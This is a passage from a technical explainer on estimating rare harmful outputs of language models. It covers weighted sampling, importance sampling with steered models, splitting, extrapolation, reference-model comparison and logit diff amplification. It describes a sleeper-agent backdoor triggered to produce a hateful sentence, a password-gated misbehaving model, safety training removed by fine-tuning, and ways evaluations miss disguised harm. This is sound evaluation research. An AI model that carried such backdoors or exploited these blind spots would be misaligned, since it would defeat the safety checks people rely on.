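w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views the post received that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant ε keeps the weight above zero. A post without a score receives a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new material stays in the sample.

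Views matter because Pinterest measures prevalence as a share of views, not posts. A language model's response usually has one reader, so an evaluator could set C to 1 and use only the second factor.

The probability of selecting a post on one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

p = w / (sum of all w)

A language model labels each selected post, with Y = 1 for a violation and Y = 0 otherwise. The risk score has no part in that label. The estimated prevalence is

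θ = (sum of C × Y/p) / (sum of C/p)

where both sums run over the sample. Dividing by p cancels the effect of the selection. If the filter's score makes a post 50 times likelier to enter the sample, it counts for a fiftieth as much when it does.

Pinterest has tens of millions of posts to choose from each day, and the software selects them in one pass. For each post, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U)/w. It keeps the posts with the smallest results, up to the day's budget. High-weight posts tend to have small results, but any post can get one. (This method never selects a post twice, so the exact formula is slightly different.)

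### Tuning the weights

A stronger tilt towards risky posts finds more violations, but the low-scoring posts that do enter the sample then count for much more. To monitor this, Dobi and colleagues report the effective sample size, or ESS. Writing a for each sampled post's C/p,

ESS = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

The ESS equals the number of labels when every a is equal, but it can be far smaller when a few posts have very large values of a.

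To set up a measurement for a new policy, Dobi and colleagues recommend these steps:

1. Decide how small a weekly change the measurement must detect, and estimate the base rate from a small pilot or a similar policy. Calculate the ESS this requires.
2. Start with ν = 1, try γ = 0 and γ = 1, and set ε below the lowest observed score.
3. Run both versions for a few days and compare the ESS, the number of violations found and the width of the confidence interval.
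4. Raise γ to find more violations while keeping the ESS above the required level, and stop at the smallest γ that finds enough. If a few posts have most of the views, lower ν.

For example, suppose the base rate is 0.5% and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative change from one week to the next. Their formulas require a daily 95% interval of about ±13% of the base rate, and therefore an effective sample size (ESS) of about 45,000 per day.

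They tested the design on 300,000 simulated posts, of which about 0.5% broke the policy. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.8 for violating posts and 0.2 for the others. For each value of γ, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 posts. The table shows four values of γ. The ESS at γ = 0 and the violating share at γ = 2 follow from their formulas and score distributions.

| γ | Violating share of the sample | ESS divided by number of labels | Interval width relative to γ = 1 |
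|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 2 | About 5% | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.01 | 2.9 |

At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample breaks the policy, yet the interval is wider than with no tilt. For two posts with equal views, one with a score of 0.2 gets 256 times the weight of one with a score of 0.8 (ignoring ε), so a single low-scoring violation can dominate the result. The estimates were also 7.5% too high on average at this setting, compared with an error of less than 1% for γ up to 2.

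The ESS is a poor guide to precision here. It falls by more than half between γ = 0 and γ = 1, but the interval becomes 46% narrower because the sample contains more violations. At γ = 1, the formula that links ESS to interval width gives an interval almost three times too wide. The ESS requirement in the tuning steps is therefore conservative, and is more useful as a warning that a few posts carry too much weight.

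In production, Pinterest uses ν = 1 and γ = 1. Across three policy areas, this raised the violating share of the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Dobi and colleagues report that they can typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5%. They keep the absolute rates confidential, so an evaluator can't tell whether the design would do as well for harm that occurs at a rate of one in a million.

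### When the score is wrong

Dobi and colleagues also made the simulated scores worse without changing the labels. In the severe case, the average score was 0.5 for violating posts and about 0.29 for the others. The violating share of the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8% and the interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. The ESS rose slightly even as precision fell, so Dobi and colleagues also monitor the number of violations. By contrast, if a hard filter's scores got worse, it would miss more harm and the measured rate would fall.

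Whenever Pinterest updates its risk model, the team runs the measurement with both the old and new scores. The two estimates should agree within their uncertainty. This is a useful check on the selection, but it could miss a kind of harm that both versions score low.

The simulation doesn't include that problem, because with its original score distributions only about one violating post in 6,000 scores below 0.2. If the 20 harmful outputs missed in the first example all had a score of exactly zero, and the average score were 0.2, with γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶ as in the simulation, the chance of selecting any of the 20 in 10,000 draws would be about one in a million. If one were selected, the estimated prevalence would jump to about 95%. The estimator corrects for selection in theory, but in practice this sample would almost always miss all 20 outputs, making it no better than a hard filter.

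An evaluator can avoid such extreme weights by using a larger ε or drawing a tenth of the sample uniformly. Neither makes the 20 outputs easy to find. With 1,000 uniform draws, she would still have a 98% chance of seeing none of them. But she could then report the upper bound of 0.3% from those draws, instead of an estimate that leaves out this harm with no sign of the omission.

### Logistic classifiers and LASER

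OpenAI has developed a selection method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which it describes as a combination of logistic classifiers and reasoning models that identifies "high-value data for evaluation". An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A logistic classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. This takes far less computation than having a reasoning model read the text.

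LASER's stated purpose is to make safety evaluation more efficient. High-value data are deliberately atypical, so an evaluator would need to know the selection probabilities to estimate the harm rate in all traffic from the rate measured on those data.

*Signals and Queries* (2026) gives some idea of what classifiers on embeddings can do. It uses them for a related task, finding the policies relevant to a conversation, starting from about ten examples per policy. Two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, both scored about 0.47 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all cut-offs, where 1 is perfect. A rule that relied on the most similar examples scored 0.40, because it couldn't correct for the general resemblance between conversations and policy text.

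A single embedding of a long conversation can also dilute its latest topic. Scoring each turn separately and taking the highest score recovers that topic. This did not improve the overall result in *Signals and Queries*, but it still seems worth testing when an evaluator is looking for one harmful turn in a long chat.

Logistic regression outputs a probability, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. If missing a harmful output is 1,000 times as bad as reading a benign one, the evaluator should read every output with a predicted probability of harm above about 0.1%. This requires probabilities that are accurate at that level. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples will greatly overstate the probability of harm when harm is rare, unless the evaluator adjusts for the difference in proportions.

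Some selection methods use active learning, which retrains the classifier after each batch of labels. This can improve the filter quickly, but the new labels come mostly from outputs that the previous version had already flagged. If the first batch contains only one kind of harm, later batches may contain little else. Including some randomly chosen outputs in every batch gives other kinds of harm some chance of entering the training data.

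### Whether filtering lowers false alarms

The calculations so far assume a reader who makes no mistakes. The judge from earlier sections, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, would produce 90 true flags and about 1,000 false ones on the full million outputs. If the filter and the judge err independently, only 1% of the benign outputs that the judge would wrongly flag pass the filter, so filtering first leaves about 10 false flags. If both err on the same borderline outputs, most of the false flags remain.

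The table assumes that the evaluator knows the average number of false flags in each case, and that the judge's recall is still 90% on harmful outputs that pass the filter.

| What the judge reads | False flags | Precision | Detection limit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random outputs | 10 | 8% | 146 |
| All 1,000,000 outputs | 1,000 | 8% | 12 |
| Filtered outputs, if 1% of the false flags remain | 10 | 88% | 1.8 |
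| Filtered outputs, if 10% remain | 100 | 42% | 5.1 |
| Filtered outputs, if 80% remain | 800 | 8% | 13 |

With independent errors, filtering gives a lower detection limit than judging every output, even though it discards 20 harmful ones. In the last row, the filter passes false flags and harmful outputs at the same rate, so precision doesn't improve and the limit is slightly higher than for the full set. The filter still saves 99% of the judging, and the limit is about 11 times lower than with a random sample of 10,000 outputs.

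When there are many false flags, the detection limit is proportional to √F/T, where F is the number of false flags and T is the number of true flags. A filter that keeps 80% of the true flags therefore lowers the limit only if it keeps less than 0.8², or 64%, of the false ones.

At Pinterest the risk model's errors probably overlap with the judge's, because a risk model trained on similar policies is likely to give high scores to the same borderline material that misleads the judge. Part of the 6- to 11-fold increase in violations may therefore be mislabeled borderline posts. A filter that uses different evidence, such as the user's reaction, might make errors that are more independent of the judge's.

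Weighted sampling doesn't remove false flags either. In the even split of 5,000 and 5,000, a judge with the same 0.1% false positive rate in both groups wrongly flags about five outputs in each. After reweighting, these count as 5 × 2 + 5 × 198, or 1,000 harmful outputs, the same number as if the judge had read every output. But the sample contains only about 46 flags, so a person can re-read them all in a little over two hours at three minutes each. The five from the rest need particular care, because wrongly confirming one adds 198 to the estimate.

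If the evaluator doesn't re-read, her choice of calibration outputs matters even more. Suppose she calibrates the judge on random outputs and then applies it to the filtered set in the last row of the table. She would expect 10 false flags and get 800, and would declare harm even if the model had produced none. Dobi and colleagues therefore reweight the human labels on their validation posts as well. They also find that in many policy areas, daily changes come less from sampling error than from inconsistent labels and shifts in what people post, and labelling more posts doesn't fix either.

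## Making rare outputs common and correcting the estimate

Weighted sampling helps an evaluator choose which outputs to read, but the model has to generate them all first. If a prompt yields a harmful response once in 100,000 tries, she needs about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of getting at least one that is harmful. Importance sampling avoids most of that work. She draws responses from an altered copy of the model that often produces harmful ones, then weights each response to estimate the harmful-response rate of the original model, called the target.

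Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, described the general problem of low probability estimation, which is finding how often a model's output has some property when random sampling is too slow to find examples. They studied single output tokens, and Angell and colleagues later applied importance sampling to complete responses.

### The probability ratio

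A language model gives every possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed prompt, let P(y) be the probability that the target writes response y, and Q(y) the probability that the altered model does. The weight of the response is

w(y) = P(y)/Q(y)

If the altered model is 1,000 times likelier than the target to write a response, each copy of it counts as a thousandth. After sampling k responses from the altered model, the evaluator estimates the prompt's elicitation probability as

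estimate = (sum of w(y) over the harmful responses) / k

The altered model writes y with probability Q(y), so on average y contributes Q(y) × P(y)/Q(y), or P(y). Summing P(y) over all harmful responses gives the target's true rate, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires only that the altered model have some chance of writing every harmful response the target can write.

Suppose the target model produces harmful responses at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and the altered model at a rate of 10%. A sample of 1,000 responses from the altered model then contains about 100 harmful ones. If these all have the same weight, that weight must be 0.00001/0.1, or 1 in 10,000, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or 1 in 100,000. The number of harmful responses has a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the standard error is about 10% of the rate. Plain sampling also needs about 100 harmful responses for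 that precision, which takes about 10 million responses in total.

We can't tell how safe the target is from the 100 hits alone, because a target with a rate of one in a billion could give the same 100 hits with much smaller weights. In earlier sections, a confirmed hit showed that the model had produced harm, but here all the evidence about the target comes from the weights.

### When the weights are unequal

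In theory, the best altered model writes only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight then equals the true rate, so one response is enough to calculate it exactly. Building this model would require already knowing what the evaluator wants to find out, so real weights are unequal.

The weights also become more unequal as responses get longer, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose each token independently multiplies or divides the weight by a random factor, typically about 1.2 (a standard deviation of 0.2 in the natural logarithm). The table uses the same 1,000 samples, 100 hits and true rate as the example.

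| Tokens that the altered model writes | Effective number of hits | Standard error relative to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, with equal weights | 100 | 9.5% |
| 25 | 37 | 16% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 74% |
| 225 | 0.01 | 900% |

In the last row, about one hit in 160 has a very large weight, and together these hits provide 69% of the rate. Slightly more than half of samples of 100 hits contain none of them, and those samples give estimates that average about 69% too low. A few other samples give estimates that are far too high, which keeps the method unbiased.

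The evaluator may not notice the problem. She can calculate an effective number of hits from her weights, using the same formula as Pinterest's effective sample size, but the result is always at least 1 if there is a hit. It also can't account for large weights she hasn't drawn.

### Tests on five open models

Angell and colleagues build the altered model with activation steering, which changes the target's internal activations as it generates text. A stronger change makes harmful outputs more common, but also makes the altered model less like the target and the weights more unequal. They therefore adjust three settings: the strength of the change, how much of the target's own token probabilities to mix in, and the point in the response at which the target takes over. After that point both models assign the same token probabilities, so later tokens don't affect the weight.

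They choose the settings that minimise a measure of distance between the altered model and the ideal one. They estimate this measure from weighted trial responses to 10% of the requests, then use one combination of settings for all requests. For each of the five models, this choice gave a lower error than the alternatives they tried at other strengths.

They checked the estimates against brute force, using the 10,000 plain responses per request described earlier. For every model, the share of requests with at least one harmful response was higher in those samples than under greedy decoding. It rose, for example, from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B.

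With 1,000 altered responses per request, most of the importance sampling estimates were close to the brute-force rates. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a plain sample of 500 would contain no harmful response about 95% of the time. Computation falls by somewhat less than the number of samples, because the evaluator must also calculate how likely the target was to write each altered response.

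A second test covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), with 20 leading but harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

### How far down the checks reach

If the true rate of harmful responses is 1 in 10,000, a brute-force sample of 10,000 responses contains one on average. When it contains one, the exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2.5 to 560 in a million, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower. Close agreement with a brute-force rate this uncertain is weak evidence that another estimate is right.

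Angell and colleagues also left out every request for which brute force found no harmful responses. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest model, that removed 82% of the requests and left about 56. The remaining brute-force rates are also biased upwards. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, only about one request in ten produces a harmful response, and the measured rate for that request is at least ten times too high. The dropped requests could still have helped check the estimates, because 10,000 clean responses put the true rate below about 3 in 10,000, and any estimate well above that would probably be wrong.

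The checks therefore support the method down to rates of about 1 in 10,000, and most strongly at 1 in 1,000 or higher. Some published estimates are far lower. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion. An evaluator would need about 600 billion plain samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such response.

The estimates were more clearly useful for finding risky wordings. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues picked the rewording with the highest estimated risk out of 25. They then drew 100 plain responses to each original request and each chosen rewording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. For Phi-4, the shares were 5% and 31%. The target model itself produced these harmful responses, so the result doesn't depend on the weights.

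### Harm that the altered model seldom produces

The most serious failure occurs when the target and the altered model misbehave in different ways. Suppose that, out of every 100,000 responses to a dangerous request, the target gives instructions openly in one and disguises the same instructions as fiction in nine. The altered model gives the instructions openly 10% of the time, but writes the fictional version only once in a million responses because the alteration removed the need for a disguise.

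A sample of 1,000 altered responses will contain about 100 sets of open instructions and almost certainly no fiction. If the weights are fairly equal, the evaluator will report a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 10%, but the true rate is ten times higher. About one sample in 1,000 includes a fictional version, whose weight of 90 raises the estimate to about 9%. The average estimate over many samples is exactly right, but 999 evaluators in 1,000 would get the low figure with its misleadingly small standard error.

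*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shows a version of this failure. Liu and colleagues used a small model that writes children's stories and counted a story as toxic if a classifier scored it at 5 or more. Angell and colleagues' method estimated a rate of 4.5 in 100,000, close to the brute-force rate of 4.4. Liu and colleagues then lowered the cut-off to 3 and reused the same samples. The brute-force rate rose to 28.9 in 100,000, but the estimate rose only to 12.1, which is 58% too low. The altered model's output was concentrated on stories that met the original cut-off.

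Revising the definition of harm after sampling is therefore likely to cause problems. An evaluator can choose a new altered model for the new definition, but she can't do this for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

Drawing a tenth of the complete responses from the target model keeps every weight at or below 10, much as including a uniform share limits the weights in weighted sampling. But harm that the altered model never produces can appear only in that tenth.

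Angell and colleagues mix the two models at each token, which is a weaker safeguard against large weights. With equal shares of the two models, the ratio for any one token can't exceed 2, but the weight over 100 tokens could in principle reach 2^100, or about 10^30.

A separate plain sample is a better check. In the example with the disguised instructions, 30,000 plain responses would contain three harmful ones on average, but only 0.3 if the estimate of 1 in 100,000 were right. Finding three would be strong evidence that the altered model was missing something, and reading them would probably show what it was missing.

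### False flags with large weights

As with weighted sampling, the judge's false flags add as much to the estimate on average as they would under plain sampling, but here a single false flag can distort it far more. In the first example, the altered model's roughly 900 benign responses represent almost all of the target's behaviour, so their average weight is about 1.1. Each real hit has a weight of only 0.0001. One false flag on a typical benign response therefore counts as much as about 11,000 real hits and raises the estimate from 0.001% to about 0.11%.

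With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the judge makes 0.9 false flags on average in this sample. About 41% of samples contain no false flags and give a good estimate. The rest usually give an estimate that is at least 100 times too high.

The weights make these errors easy to find. The evaluator can sort the flagged responses by weight and re-read them from the top, since a false flag that substantially changes the estimate will be near the start of the list.

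### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

An evaluator who doesn't trust the weights can instead blend the less safe model with the target. She averages their logits, the raw scores each model gives to possible next tokens before calculating probabilities, and samples responses from the blend. Let a be the target's share in the average, so that a = 0 is the less safe model and a = 1 is the target. She measures how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of a where compliance is common, then extends the trend to a = 1.

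For example, if compliance is 10% at a = 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives 0.01% for the target. A few thousand responses are enough to measure the three rates roughly.

In a test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the compliance rate was close to a straight line wherever compliance was below 50%. The test took harmful requests that had produced no compliance in 100 tries and measured how well each method predicted which of them would produce some in 100,000. Extrapolation matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it beat importance sampling.

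The comparison with importance sampling was not quite fair, because the weighted responses came directly from the fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues recommend. The task also rewards ranking the requests correctly, which a method could do even if all its estimated rates were ten times too high. (Goodfire's *model diff amplification*, from an AI interpretability company, uses differences between two models' logits to bring out rare behaviours, but doesn't estimate their rate.)

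Unlike importance sampling, extrapolation can be biased even in theory. If the line bends between a = 0.8 and a = 1, the estimate will be wrong, and more samples will reduce its variance but not its bias. Extrapolation can also miss the disguised instructions in the earlier example, because the trend reflects whatever kind of harm is common in the blends.

### Splitting promising responses

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from molecular simulation, needs no altered model. The target writes every token, but the evaluator spends more of her budget on responses that seem to be heading towards harm. It works as follows:

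1. Start N responses, each with weight 1/N.
2. Pause after a few tokens and sort the partial responses into groups that seem similarly likely to end in harm.
3. Copy or discard responses at random until each group has about the same number, and share the group's total weight equally among them.
4. Let the target continue each response, and repeat until all are complete.
5. Add up the weights of the harmful responses.

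Suppose 98 of 100 partial responses begin as refusals and two begin cooperatively. After step 3 there are 50 of each. The cooperative ones still have a total weight of 2%, or 0.04% each, so the copying doesn't change the expected result.

This estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it very imprecise. A partial response often gives little sign of how it will end, so a harm classifier's score is a poor basis for grouping in the early steps. Liu and colleagues got better results by grouping responses according to the model's internal activations at first and the classifier's score later.

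The experiment compared the methods on toxic stories, with 14,336 samples per run and 40 runs per method. Brute-force sampling put the rate of toxic stories at 1.24 in 100,000. The table's figures for plain sampling are calculated from that rate, and its last two columns are per 100,000.

| Method | Toxic share of samples | Runs with an estimate of zero | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs |
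|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.001% | 84% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Altered model, as in Angell and colleagues | 45% | 11% | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Splitting, random groups | 0.1% | 91% | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| Splitting, classifier score only | 97% | 6% | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Splitting, activations then score | 77% | 3% | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Producing many harmful outputs doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Splitting by classifier score made 97% of the samples toxic, but its estimates varied more between runs than those from plain sampling would. The best version had a variance about 2.2 times lower than plain sampling, which is a useful but modest gain.

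The altered model's results also show that a single run can be misleading. With an effective number of 747 toxic samples per run, one would expect a standard error of about 4%, but the standard deviation between runs was more than twice the average estimate. An evaluator should therefore repeat the whole procedure several times, including the choice of altered model, and report the spread of the results.

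Liu and colleagues report that their best version came within 4.2% of the brute-force rate, but this was partly luck. The standard deviation between runs was 2.0, so the average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%. The brute-force rate is also uncertain by about 28%, because it is based on 13 toxic stories in a million.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per run. For hate and harassment, the brute-force rate was 3.8%, and the average estimates were 2.1% from the altered model and 3.2% from splitting. But plain sampling works well at such rates, and with 1,024 samples its standard error would be about 16% of the rate. Only 1.9% of the altered model's samples were harmful, a lower rate than the target's own, so the alteration had evidently not made harm more common. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well Angell and colleagues' method works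 when the alteration does make harm more common.

### Searching with a score

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also sample without altering the model's internals. They start with a complete response, cut it at a random point and let the model rewrite the rest. A rule accepts or rejects each new version so that, over many steps, responses with high scores on some measure become more common by a known factor. They repeat this with ten strengths of bias in each direction and combine the samples to recover the original distribution.

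Dorman and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model, using a readability formula as the score to find stories too hard for children. With about 400 million tokens, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million plain samples of about the same total length could show. No brute-force estimate exists for the rarest scores. Some of the method's estimates there changed by nearly their full size when the researchers doubled the number of steps, and they conclude that these estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

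Unexpectedly, many of the stories the search found with the highest reading age consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, which the formula counts as very long words. In a harm evaluation, a search guided by a judge's score could similarly collect outputs that the judge mistakenly scores high, so someone needs to read what it finds.

Dorman and colleagues point out that the method needs a score that changes gradually. A judge that labels nearly everything benign can't guide the search, so an evaluator would need a related score that rises as a response gets closer to harm. The basic method needs only the model's completions, so an outside evaluator could use it on a closed model if the developer lets her supply the start of a response.

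### Rare outputs from random inputs

In Wu and Hilton's original problem, the randomness comes from the input. The model always chooses its likeliest next token, and the task is to estimate how often a random input makes it choose a particular token. They used eight kinds of random input and three tiny models with one, two or four layers. The rates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use as much computation as about 65,000 plain samples require.

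"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling, which makes certain inputs more common and leaves the model unchanged, with methods that need no example of the rare output. One of these methods records the model's activations for random inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns about 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only approximately true.

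Importance sampling gave the best results in Wu and Hilton's tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they did this work, is nevertheless more interested in the other approach, because finding an example may sometimes be impossible. ARC illustrates this with a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the outputs as random. Similarly, if a model misbehaves only after seeing a secret password, neither steering nor splitting is likely to find the password.

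The ranking of methods depends on how the comparison treats estimates of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which an evaluator wouldn't know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison without this adjustment and finds that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate.

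The same paper introduces a form of multilevel splitting, a method that estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. For example, nine stages that each keep the best 10% of samples reach a probability of one in a billion. In this version, each sample is a set of activations near the model's final layer, and its score measures how close the chosen token is to becoming the most likely one. After each stage, the method copies the surviving samples and varies them at random without letting their scores fall below the current cutoff.

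Splitting gave less biased estimates than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did better when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike, while recombination did better when the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily. A safety evaluator may reasonably prefer a method that errs on the high side. Splitting also relies on a fitted distribution of activations, so it may count activations that no real text would produce.

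These tests include brute-force checks at much lower rates than Angell and colleagues' tests do, because the models are small enough to run on 4.3 billion plain samples. Even so, an output with a rate of one in a billion is expected only about four times in that many samples, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. The inputs were strings of independent random tokens, and ARC acknowledges that a simple filter could block any single dangerous token.

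## Removing the background by comparison with a reference model

The altered models in the previous section were less safe than the target. An evaluator can also compare the target with a reference model she already trusts, such as the previous release. If the judge makes about as many mistakes on both models, the evaluator can subtract the reference model's flags from the target's.

### Subtracting flags

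Suppose an evaluator judges 100,000 outputs from the tested model and 100,000 from the reference model, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. Each set contains about 100 false flags, which cancel on average when she subtracts the reference model's flag count from the tested model's. She doesn't need to know the false positive rate, as long as it is the same for both models.

The random variation in the two counts doesn't cancel, because the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances. If neither model produces harm, the difference has a standard deviation of √(100 + 100), or 14.1 flags, compared with 10 when she knows the background exactly. Replacing B with 2B in the earlier formulas gives

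threshold = 1.645√(2B) = 23.3 extra flags

detection limit = 2.71 + 3.29√(2B) = 49.2 extra flags

With a known background, the limit was about 36 extra flags, or a prevalence of 40 in 100,000. Comparison with a reference model raises it to 55 in 100,000. An evaluator who estimated the false positive rate from 100,000 human-labelled benign outputs would have the same limit, but the comparison requires no human labelling. If she judges a million reference outputs and divides their flag count by ten, the limit falls to 37 extra flags.

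She can do better still by giving both models the same prompts. Some prompts, such as a question about storing chemicals safely, probably cause false flags whichever model answers. Suppose 90 of each model's 100 false flags fall on the same prompts. Those 90 cancel, and only the other 10 from each model add noise. The variance falls from 200 to 20, so the threshold is 1.645√20, or 7.4 extra flags.

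| Comparison | Threshold (extra flags) | Detection limit (extra flags) | Limit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background known exactly | 16.4 | 35.6 | 40 |
| Reference model, different prompts | 23.3 | 49.2 | 55 |
| Same prompts, half of the false flags shared | 16.4 | 35.6 | 40 |
| Same prompts, 90% of the false flags shared | 7.4 | 17.4 | 19 |

If the models share more than half of the false flags, the paired comparison is more sensitive than subtracting the expected number of false flags, even when the false positive rate is known exactly. The reference model's flags partly reflect how many prompts in this particular set tend to cause false flags, which the evaluator can't learn from the average rate.

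She counts only the prompts on which the two labels disagree, meaning that one model's output was flagged and the other's was not. If the models are equally harmful, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss (this is McNemar's test). With 20 disagreements, a split of 15 to 5 or worse against the new model occurs by chance 2.1% of the time, and 14 to 6 or worse occurs 5.8% of the time. The exact cut-off for 20 disagreements is therefore an excess of 10, slightly stricter than the formula's 7.4.

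Subtraction removes the judge's mistakes, but it also removes harm that the two models share. If both produce harmful outputs at a rate of 2 in 10,000, the average difference is zero. The result therefore measures a change, and the evaluator can infer something about the new model's own rate only with separate evidence about the reference model.

The comparison also depends on the judge having the same error rates on both models. If its false positive rate is 0.10% on the reference model and 0.15% on the new one, as in the earlier example of a shared calibration set, the new model gets 50 extra flags on average. In the unpaired comparison, she would then declare an increase in harm about 95% of the time, even if neither model had produced any harmful outputs.

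### Checking as the outputs arrive

A developer who updates a model often may want to check the comparison after every batch of prompts. With an ordinary test, each check adds another chance of a false positive. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that the evaluator can stop at any time.

Both models answer the same prompts, and a classifier scores each answer between 0 and 1. The evaluator starts with an imaginary stake of 1. On each new prompt, she bets that the two scores will differ in a way that a small neural network has learned from earlier prompts. She declares a change if the stake reaches 20. If the models behave identically, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. She can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores small changes.

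Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning them, then tested for a change in toxicity. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of the changes within 2,000 samples, even for the versions closest to the original. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

These were large changes in common behaviour. Under the test's rules, each prompt can at most slightly less than double the stake, so reaching 20 takes at least five informative prompts. If the new model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 50,000 prompts on average, even with a perfect classifier and a network already trained to detect the misbehaviour.

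### Logit diff amplification

All these comparisons need harmful outputs to appear. In August 2025, Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath described a way to make them appear more often, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Most later work calls the method logit diff amplification. At each token, the software calculates the logits of the model before and after some stage of training, and exaggerates the change:

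amplified logits = after + α × (after − before)

It draws the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats. At α = 0 this is the new model, and at α = −1 it is the reference model. In terms of probabilities, the formula means

amplified probability ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful answer's first word from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a factor of 100. Amplification with α = 1 multiplies the probability by 100 again, which gives about 9% after rescaling. With α = 0.3, the result is only about 0.4%. Later tokens can add to the effect because the software amplifies the change at every token.

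Goodfire reports three case studies, all on small open models.

| Model | Ordinary rate of the behaviour | Amplified rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through a training stage | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Sleeper agent, without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The first is a test of emergent misalignment. Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned separate models on different mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked each an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. For the model trained on 5% bad advice, an evaluator would need about 30,000 ordinary responses for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, but only about 90 amplified responses. The labels are debatable. Of six randomly chosen flagged answers that Goodfire published, one suggests getting a gun, while another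 recommends building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

The OLMo study examined reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers asked the model for something hurtful to say about a birthday party. It refused in all 50,000 tries before this training and in all 50,000 after 5% of it, but by the end it complied once in 100 tries. With amplification, compliance already appeared after 5% of the training, so a developer could notice such a change early and stop the training.

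The sleeper agent is a model trained to repeat a hateful sentence whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Its backdoor was leaky, meaning that the model occasionally produced the sentence without the trigger, and amplification made this about a hundred times more frequent. Bringing out such behavior without the trigger would be very useful against real backdoors, but a backdoor that changed nothing in the absence of its trigger would leave no difference to amplify. The size of the increase is also uncertain. If the ordinary rate comes from two cases in 10,000, its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 in 10,000, so the increase could be anywhere from about 30-fold to 800-fold.

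### Why the amplified rate is not the real one

Goodfire presents the method as a way to find undesired behaviour and warns that it overestimates how common the behaviour is. In the case studies, three amplified rates between 1 in 25 and 1 in 50 correspond to ordinary rates of 1 in 5,000, 1 in 10,000 and, by the rule of three, a rate below 6 in 100,000. The amplified rate for OLMo isn't a forecast of the fully trained model's rate either, because it was four times as high.

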